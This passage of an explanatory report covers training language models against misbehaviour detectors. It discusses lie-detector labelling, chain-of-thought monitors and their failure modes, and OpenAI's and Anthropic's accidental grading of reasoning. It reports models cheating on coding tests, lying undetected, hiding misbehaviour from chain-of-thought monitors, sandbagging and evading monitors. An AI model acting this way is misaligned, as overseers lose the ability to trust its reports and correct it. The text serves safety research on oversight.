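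The rules slowed the first behaviour but didn't prevent it. On new requests in the rewarded style, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and roughly matched the original by step 120. Cheating also increased with or without character training. On one set of coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating or special-casing the tests, the original model's rate rose from 3% to 38%.

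The effects elsewhere were mixed:

- **Harmful actions by agents.** On a separate test, all models took harmful actions more often after the first kind of training and slightly more often after the second.
- **Lying.** After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often on factual questions, while the character-trained models hardly changed. One character-trained model lied more after learning to cheat, but ordinary training on bug fixing also increased lying, so the cheating may not have been the cause.
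- **Extreme misconduct.** The rate of the broad, flagrant misalignment reported in some earlier work stayed near zero.
- **Other cheating.** On simple writing tasks unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model.

Rewarding the model for following its rules in ordinary conversations did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks, even when those conversations made up about a quarter of each training step. A developer therefore can't assume that rewarding good behaviour in one setting will offset missed cases in another.

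Character training also changed how the models explained harmful answers. In 92% of cases, a character-trained model's reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. A monitor could look for such arguments. But on one of the two sets of coding tasks, monitors set to a 2% FPR caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating. The researchers think these models tended to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to recognise.

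These experiments test one 20-billion-parameter model, with only one character-training run for each set of rules. They also reward misconduct far more consistently than training with a good detector would. In the first experiment, half of the training prompts were in the style that called for harmful answers, and in the second, the model could cheat in every environment. If a detector catches 90% of bad answers, training at first rewards only the 10% it misses, although that share can grow if the misses are systematic. The results therefore show what could happen after a model has learned to exploit missed cases, but not how likely it is to learn to do so.

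Even a few missed cases may matter when a developer uses a detector to filter training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Of eight models trained without the recorded solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

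## Does training on a detector's verdict improve behaviour, or only the score?

If a model triggers fewer flags after training, it may behave better, or its misbehaviour may have shifted to kinds that the detector misses. To tell these apart, researchers need a way to identify bad answers that doesn't rely on the detector. Cundy and Gleave designed their lie-detection experiment to provide one.

### An experiment in which the truth is known

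Language models wrote the roughly 65,000 examples in the DolusChat data set. Each example has some background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts, so the label doesn't depend on guesses about the model's intent.

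Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to build a lie detector, a linear probe fitted by logistic regression to Llama 3.1 8B's middle-layer activations at the end of an answer. It ranked lies above truthful answers with an AUC of 0.993. They kept another 5% for the final evaluation and used the remaining 90% for training.

The detector influenced only the preference labels. The set-up assumes that an ordinary labeller believes a plausible lie, while a more expensive expert reviews every flagged answer and recognises the lies among them. Software simulated this labelling without any human participants. It gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, then drew the preferred answer at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of being preferred to a truthful answer.

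The paper gives a detected lie a 5% chance of being preferred to the truth, but its formula gives σ(−1 − 1), or about 12%. The 5% is probably a slip, since it would fit a reward gap of three points, which is the gap between a detected and an undetected lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the same group, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

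Under this scheme, a lie that the detector misses still gets the highest reward. Developers might use the scheme anyway because it saves expert labels. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the detector needs 300 lies to learn from. Experts would have to label about 3,000 answers to find them. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the detector would then flag another 15,000 answers for experts to review, and a lie would score −0.4 points on average. If the experts instead labelled 18,000 randomly chosen answers, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie would score 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 points on average, more than the truth. Cundy and Gleave give 1.475 for the random checks, which leads to the same conclusion.

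### When the models became honest

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on the preferred answers to get a reference model. They then trained it further, either with DPO on the labelled pairs or with a reward model and GRPO. They used GPT-4o to classify the trained models' answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

With GRPO, the result depended sharply on the detector. Above a certain TPR the models were largely honest, and below it they lied in more than 85% of their answers. The paper places this switch at a TPR of about 75%, 70% or 60% in different passages, so its exact position is uncertain. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the TPR fell and stayed under 25% for realistic detectors. The paper examines three of the trained models in more detail, on 100 prompts each:

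| Training method | Detector's TPR during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, often in examples where, according to the prompt, outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. The first and third models lied less often than this, even though their labels rewarded undetected lies, so in these two cases training on the detector's verdicts improved behaviour as well as the score.

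The second model appeared honest because almost all of its answers fell below the detector's threshold, but 93% of them were lies. Many of the lies still scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. But a developer would have had to suspect a problem before trying this.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate (TPR) of about 68%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β, the weight of the penalty, was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell steeply as β rose. At a TPR of about 91%, changing β had much less effect. With DPO, changing β made no significant difference.

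Cundy and Gleave explain the gap between the two algorithms by exploration. With GRPO, the model generates its own answers during training and can discover which lies earn a high reward. A model trained with DPO sees only fixed pairs, so it may learn how often lies are labelled as the better answer without learning which ones are. At a TPR of 82%, the lie is labelled as the better answer in about 23% of pairs, or 17% using the paper's figure of 5%. The DPO model lied in 15% of its answers, which is much closer to these rates than any GRPO result with a weak detector.

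### Could random errors explain the switch?

The rewards make it possible to calculate when lying should pay. If the detector misses lies at random, a lie earns on average

TPR × (−1) + (1 − TPR) × 2 = 2 − 3 × TPR.

The truth earns 1, so training should favour it whenever the TPR is above one third. Cundy and Gleave give this formula but don't compare it with the point where their models switched. That comparison and the rest of the arithmetic here are not from their paper.

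The switch came at a TPR of 60–75%, about twice the value the formula predicts. At a TPR of 57%, lies scored only 0.29 points on average, yet the model lied in 93% of its answers. If the detector's errors had been random, the optimal policy at the β of 0.1 used in these runs would have lied in far less than 1% of its answers.

Correcting two simplifications in the formula wouldn't close the gap. First, the reward model is trained on comparisons, not on the points themselves. If it learned only the average preference, it would score truthful responses higher at any TPR above 38%. Second, the formula ignores the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the mostly honest reference model. Including it would put the predicted switch at an even lower TPR.

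Systematic errors by the detector are the more likely explanation. The TPR of 57% was measured on the lies in DolusChat, and a model trained with GRPO can write different ones. Lying earns more reward than honesty once the detector catches less than a third of the model's own lies. The detector caught almost none of the lies written by the model trained at a TPR of 57%.

The arithmetic can't rule out other causes, such as a reward model that overrates some lies for reasons unrelated to the detector. The researchers also doubt that the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies fully explains the switch. With a more powerful reward model, this ability rose only from about 35% to 55% as the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, while lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. A small β could produce such a jump by magnifying a modest advantage in reward.

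Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic detector errors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, repeating each set-up with ten random seeds. Each flag took 3 points off the model's reward, as much as a correct solution earned. They tried two real detectors, a probe and a language model acting as judge, and most runs still ended in cheating. They also simulated detectors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. Simulated detectors that were right 90% or 70% of the time matched or beat the real ones, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training.

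The result at 90% matches the expected rewards. Wong and colleagues calculate that a cheat earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. At 70%, they calculate about 1.4 for a cheat and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so cheating should still have been the better strategy. The comparison at 70% is therefore stronger evidence that the real detectors performed badly than that random errors are beneficial.

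Accuracy before training also poorly predicted which real detectors would stay accurate during it. Four language models were about equally accurate as judges on a labelled test set, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

### Cases where behaviour did improve

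Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to improve detectors for flattery and invented facts. They lowered the thresholds to catch more bad answers and replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which give a model more chances to earn its reward honestly. In the programming tasks, all unmonitored runs on the hard problems led to cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones. They also used a stronger judge. When the detector was a probe, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

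In the flattery task, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The reward gave a model partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. With the improved judge, the rate of flattery was 23.2 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, with no loss of accuracy. With the improved probe, it was 22.4 points lower, and accuracy dropped by 1.2 points. Both flattery rates matched the rate in models trained without the faulty reward.

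The other task, writing short biographies, rewarded detail so strongly that the model learned to invent facts. The original judge had no effect on the rate of invention, while the improved judge cut it by 86.2 percentage points and the improved probe by only 9. The improved probe had detected 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

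A heavier penalty generally suppressed cheating better, but when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. They conclude that no method they tried completely removed the unwanted behaviour without affecting performance.

### Penalising a model for its reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) is the best-known warning about training on a detector's verdict. It describes training in which the reward included the verdict of a detector that reads the chain of thought. This was tempting because, in an earlier training run, a detector that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of the instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 60% for one that read only the actions.

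The researchers trained a smaller reasoning model to repair code. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the original tests. This measured cheating independently of the detector, but it missed other cheats, such as hard-coded answers. GPT-4o was the detector and read only the model's chain of thought.

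In the baseline run, the model was rewarded for passing the tests. It cheated more and more often, and by halfway through training the detector recognised almost every case. In the second run, the model also had to avoid being flagged by the detector. It produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the baseline, so the penalty did improve behaviour. But it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call "a fairly high rate", and the detector's true positive rate fell to nearly zero. According to OpenAI, the penalty doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

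Early in training, the penalised model solved more tasks than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, undetected cheating began to rise quickly. Baker and colleagues could see this only because they had built tasks with a separate measure of cheating. Developers lack such a measure for most real work, so they could not tell when to stop training and keep the better model. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the chain of thought free of training pressure, even if the model performs somewhat worse.

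The experiment probably overstates how much cheating would escape a detector that reads everything, because its detector had no access to the model's actions. The researchers restricted the detector to isolate the effect on the model's reasoning. They also note that more complicated cheats may be harder to carry out without open reasoning, though they expect this protection to weaken as models become more capable.

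Later work has found that reasoning can become less informative even when training does not penalise it directly. Wong and colleagues report that detectors that read only a model's outputs may have this effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as another cause. In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of tests, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, to study how well detectors can use the reasoning as developers scale up reinforcement learning and other parts of training.

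Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on short programming tasks while under pressure from a detector, and trained it further without one. The new reward was higher when an answer was much more probable after the reasoning that led to it than after other reasoning the model had written for the same task, which encourages reasoning that carries information about the answer. A second term discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, to make it harder for the model to give familiar words a private meaning.

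| Model | Cheated | Cheating caught (TPR) | Other solutions flagged (FPR) | Tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| After the repair, both terms | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |
| After the repair, first term only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

With both terms, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The detector still missed more than three in five of the remaining cases. Anwar and colleagues deliberately chose a starting model that cheated often and rarely revealed it, so the method may help less on an ordinary model.

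### How far do these results carry over to large models?

Cundy and Gleave trained models of at most 8 billion parameters to be honest, using one data set and a fixed rule in place of real labellers. Real labellers also care whether an answer is useful, which DolusChat doesn't measure, and undetected lies may not fool them as consistently as the rule implies. Llama had already learned to be fairly honest before the experiment, so starting from a less honest model could change the results.

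Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the effect of model size with Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. At a TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The opposite trend was possible, because a larger reward model could have learned more easily which lies the detector misses. Still, 14% is high for a detector that catches 99% of the lies in its data set. If the same threshold applied to the trained model's answers, the detector caught at most 86 lies for every 14 it missed, so its TPR on those answers was no higher than 86%.

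The follow-up doesn't show what would happen with a weak KL penalty, because the researchers adjusted β automatically to hold the KL divergence near 0.15 in every run. Weak penalties are common in the training of reasoning models. With a mediocre detector, Cundy and Gleave's models lied most when the penalty was weak. The follow-up also used DolusChat and didn't test reasoning models.

### Four recommendations and the case for each

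Cundy and Gleave's first recommendation is to use a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) above 90% on the relevant kind of data. In their experiment, GRPO models of all three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) rarely lied when the detector's TPR was that high. Lowering the detector's threshold is enough to reach such a TPR, but it also increases false positives. With their detector, a TPR of 91% meant a false positive rate of about 1%, and a TPR above 99% meant a false positive rate of more than 10%.

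When an expert reviews each flag, those false alarms mainly take up the expert's time. In a cheaper variant, the software rejects every flagged answer without review. Cundy and Gleave's first tests of this variant suggested that lying increases again when the TPR rises above 90%, perhaps because false alarms give the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the variant works about as well as expert review as long as the FPR stays low.

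The hardest condition to meet is that the detector's training data be relevant. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set the true positive rate to 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama 70B and 1.9% for Qwen 32B. Detectors trained on other data sets wrongly flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. Even with the same prompts, a detector trained on text from other models could flag more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers. The researchers therefore advise developers to improve the detector's training data before anything else.

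Second, Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy algorithms such as DPO, which give the model less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. This helps most when the detector is mediocre. GRPO with a very good detector produced a model that lied less (8%) than DPO with a weaker one (15%). Off-policy training also slightly reduces performance. Variants of DPO that sample new answers during training may protect less, because they bring back exploration.

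The third recommendation is strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest reference model. The effect of β at a TPR of about 68% supports it, as does another study that Hollinsworth and colleagues cite, in which researchers used deception probes directly in reinforcement learning and a sufficiently strong KL penalty prevented the model from learning to evade them. But the penalty holds the model close to the reference whether or not the reference is honest, so developers have to test the reference for deception first. A strong penalty also limits how much else the model can learn, so developers of the largest models may not accept it.

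Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring with a detector that was not used for labelling. When they trained a model using a detector with a true positive rate of 57%, only a separate check by GPT-4o revealed that the model was lying. But a separate detector can share the first one's weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three other judges that were not used in training.

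## Should some detectors be kept out of training?

A separate detector can independently check a trained model only if the developer kept the detector out of training. Researchers disagree about which detectors to hold back, especially monitors that read the chain of thought.

### The case for leaving the chain of thought alone

Once a developer has trained a model on a detector's scores, a low score alone no longer shows that the model behaves well. This matters most for the chain of thought, because developers have few alternatives to it. OpenAI argued in March 2025 that people can't realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code from a programmer better than they are, but a monitor can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI called the openness of that reasoning "very fragile" under direct supervision.

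OpenAI's researchers therefore advised against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, though they hoped that later research would find a safe way to train on it. The blogger thezvi quotes and welcomes this advice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, whose title is more strongly worded than OpenAI's position.

A reader replying to *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post about models that misbehave deliberately and hide it, points out that companies have incentives to declare a problem solved. Outsiders will find it harder to prove them wrong if the most obvious monitor now shows only clean results. The reader recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible unless the developer has other trusted detectors with unrelated errors, and doubts that anyone has such detectors today.

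The post adds that visible misbehaviour can be useful. Developers can show it to others as evidence of the risk, and may be able to use it to estimate how often later models will do the same thing less openly.

### The case for correcting what a detector finds

RLHF already trains models on imperfect detectors such as the reward model, which nobody proposes to leave out of the reward. When a monitor has found the same fault a thousand times, the developer learns almost nothing from the next case, but that case may still harm a user. The post's author answers the reply with the example of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task. A single case does little harm, but researchers can't rely on a model for safety work while it sandbags often.

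The experiments described earlier support this position when the detector is accurate on the relevant data, training stays close to an honest reference model, and a separate check can confirm the result.

The post also offers a way to decide. It sorts the models that a training process might produce into three groups: aligned models, "weak schemers", which the monitor catches at least some of the time, and "strong schemers", which it never catches. Let a, w and s be the probabilities of getting each. If training on the monitor rules out every weak schemer and changes nothing else, the new probability of a strong schemer is

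s_new = s / (a + s).

With invented values of 60%, 30% and 10% for a, w and s, the probability of an aligned model rises from 60% to 86%, but the probability of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to 14%.

Training may do better than this if it teaches something general about good behaviour. Let R be the factor by which it raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. Then

s_new = s / (s + R × a),

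which is lower than s only when

R > 1 + w / a.

In the example, R has to exceed 1.5. If the monitor had caught twice as many candidate models, so that w was 60% and a was 30%, R would have to exceed 3. A developer should therefore be more cautious about training on a monitor that flags many candidate models. More examples usually make training work better, but w counts flagged models, not flagged examples, so a thousand flagged answers from one model are less worrying than a few from each of many separately trained models.

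Nobody can measure s directly, and R is not much easier to measure. The author suggests building several monitors, training on some and testing with the rest, but accepts that the result might not hold for behaviour the test doesn't cover. In the post's worked example, the author decides against training because there is too little evidence.

The formula also treats a strong schemer as the only outcome that matters. A developer about to give a model wide powers might worry about weak schemers too, and accept a slightly higher risk of a strong schemer in exchange for a much better chance of an aligned model.

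The case for training with a detector is therefore strongest where the developer can check behaviour without it. Hidden tests can show whether a model still cheats on programming tasks, and medical questions with known answers can show whether it still agrees with a patient's wrong guess. No such check exists for deliberate deception about the model's own aims, so an error there would be much harder to discover.

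The post assumes a simple choice between training on the flagged examples and leaving them alone, but it recommends first studying the examples and repairing whatever caused them. OpenAI's staff did this when they fixed the faulty programming environments by hand.

### Some detectors train, others test

As a compromise, a developer with several detectors can put some in the reward and use the others only for testing. For example, the developer can train on monitors that read answers and actions, and hold back those that read the chain of thought.

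How well this works depends on whether the detectors miss the same cases. Take 1,000 bad answers and two detectors, each with a TPR of 90%, so that each misses 100. The numbers are invented:

| | Missed by both | Held-out detector's TPR on what the training detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 10 | 90% |
| Largely shared errors | 70 | 30% |

The two pairs look equally good on an ordinary test set. But if training leaves only the bad answers that the training detector misses, the held-out detector catches 90% of them in one case and 30% in the other. Developers should therefore measure how many of the training detector's misses the held-out detector catches. This takes a lot of labelled data, because 1,000 bad answers yield only 100 misses. With 100 misses, a rate of 30% can be estimated to within about nine percentage points.

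Detectors tend to share errors when they were trained on the same examples or on labels from the same model, or when they read the same part of the output. Using a different language model as judge only partly protects against this. Wong and colleagues found that three judges not used in training also became less accurate. A monitor that reads network logs probably shares fewer errors with one that reads the answer.

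Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the monitor will stay accurate. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training only on outputs can make the chain of thought less informative, and identifies two causes. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may carry the habit over into its reasoning. Because each token depends on those before it, a reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper proposes a mitigation for each cause.

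### Choosing among models by a monitor's score

A developer who uses a monitor only for testing will still act on the result, usually by rejecting a model that does badly. This also selects for models with low monitor scores, though less strongly than using the scores as a reward in training does.

Suppose 30% of a company's training recipes produce a well-behaved model, and a held-out test passes 90% of the good models and 20% of the bad ones. The company trains a model, discards it if it fails, and tries another recipe until one passes. The chance that this model is good is

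0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%.

That is the same chance as after a single pass without any discarding, so the test remains just as informative. If the company instead put the test in the reward and every bad model learned to pass it, a pass would provide no information, so the chance would still be 30%.

In practice, a company may compare many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and keep the one with the best score. If one candidate in a hundred is a bad model that outscores every good one, the chance of having at least one such model is about 5% among five candidates, 40% among 50 and 99% among 500. Rejecting models below a fixed standard avoids this particular problem, because the chance that a passing model is bad doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

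The simple calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. Two checkpoints from the same run share most of their history, so testing a slightly later one after a failure is hardly a new attempt. Staff who study why a model failed and then adjust the training recipe also carry information from the test into training. They often should, because otherwise they would repeat the mistake, but each such repair makes passing the next test weaker evidence.

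Selection still puts far less pressure on the monitor than reinforcement learning does. The limit given earlier for best-of-n sampling also applies here, and n is small when each candidate is a training run that costs millions.

### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained on chains of thought by mistake. Some graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) had access to the reasoning of the models being trained. OpenAI had shown a draft of its report to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes and assesses the findings.

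The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete records of the model's attempts at a task. OpenAI found the problem after it built software to detect this kind of exposure and ran it on past training runs. It then looked for damage in several ways:

- **Effect on the grader.** It compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference.
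- **Monitorability during training.** It tracked a measure of how well a monitor can use the reasoning, which Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages.
- **A repeated run.** It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Separate experiments.** It graded reasoning on purpose to see how much pressure would change it. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the amounts tested were not enough to change the properties OpenAI measured.

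OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models.

It is still unclear whether seeing the reasoning had a small effect on OpenAI's grader. The grader with access to the reasoning agreed with the grader without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. Redwood's reviewer argues that if those last two disagreed 3% of the time, the comparison couldn't rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the verdicts. The reviewer would have preferred a more direct measure, the average difference in reward between the two kinds of grader divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

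The review describes a case consistent with all the published evidence. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only there. The model could learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. These trajectories would be 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or about one in 67,000. The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case these trajectories would contain about 150 million. The review's own figure is ten times higher because the reviewer used 1% instead of 0.1%. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much pressure a small share amounts to.

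The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still recognise a harmful action from the reasoning. But the suppression would remove evidence about the model's motives, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

How convincing all this is depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to its report at the reviewer's request, but some of its assurances still rest on evidence it hasn't shared. The reviewer finds the report reasonable assuming the missing information is favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming OpenAI chose what to reveal in order to reassure.

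The review also warns against focusing on such accidents. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and training on answers can also affect the reasoning. Either could plausibly matter more than 1.5% of one model's trajectories.

### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake earlier and on a larger scale. Its documents disclosed three cases, which Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* brings together:

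| Model | Reasoning exposed to the reward | Cause, on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No share given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | A technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | A different technical error, unnoticed for a long time |

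A reader's comment under the post quotes Anthropic as saying that the largest error affected only three kinds of training environment: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

Redwood Research praises Anthropic for reporting all this but criticises Anthropic's processes. It argues that Anthropic should have changed them after the small error in Opus 4.6 so that the mistake couldn't recur. Redwood speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that one person would have found the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and would have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks, in time to protect Mythos.

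The post also gives reasons to judge Anthropic less harshly. Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority, and Redwood doesn't treat the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but that the accidents are not the main reason. He suspects that ordinary training is, because the models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to look at.

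Redwood's post praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that they had affected the reward after all. It had put much effort into avoiding this mistake and had a good reputation for doing so, but still needed an automatic search to discover it.

### What OpenAI requires now

OpenAI has since made monitorability part of its formal safety process. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. A safety case is a complete, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

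OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews select among models without training them on a monitor's score.

GPT-6 Astra made the need for such measurements clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

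These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do but are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

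The drop in monitorability makes that last result harder to interpret. Flags would fall by half if Astra misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved as often as before and the monitor's TPR dropped from 80% to 40%. OpenAI's other tests favour the first explanation.

Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack. He said the company was still investigating why monitorability was falling. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

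Outsiders are also starting to check some of these claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

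### Keeping monitors and rewards apart in practice

The accidents happened at companies where many employees understand the risk, so a written policy is not enough, and the training software has to enforce it.

The simplest rule is to withhold the chain of thought from reward code by default. Shared software can remove the reasoning before the trajectory reaches any grader, so that dozens of teams don't each have to remember to do it. A team that wants an exception then has to ask for one, which leaves a record.

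Developers also need to check that the rule works. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact text that reaches the reward function. The chance of finding at least one exposed chain of thought depends on how common the fault is:

| Share of episodes affected | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
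| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% (earlier Opus 4.6 error, at most) | 1% | 10% | 95% |

A person can read 100 samples in an afternoon but not 30,000, so finding rare faults takes software. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a finished trajectory and rerunning the reward function. If the reward changes by more than its normal variation, the reasoning has leaked into it. This test could miss a grader that receives the reasoning but rarely uses it, which is the case that worried Redwood's reviewer at OpenAI. Developers can catch that by placing a random string in the reasoning and searching the grader's input for it. Redwood also advises extra checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error was concentrated.

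Removing the reasoning from the grader's input blocks only one of the ways a detector can influence a model. A detector can also influence the model if it is used to filter training data, label preference pairs or choose which checkpoint to keep. Live monitoring of training runs can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. If a monitor stops an episode and the software then gives that episode no reward, the monitor has become part of the reward.

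For each run, the developer therefore needs a record of every detector, its version, its inputs and what happened as a result. The record should also name the earlier models whose outputs went into the training data, because a new model can inherit the effects of a detector that never scored it. Apollo's assessors will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and its records of interventions in training. If those records are complete, the assessors could establish which detectors were actually held out of a run. For its older models, OpenAI could find this out only by searching them after release.
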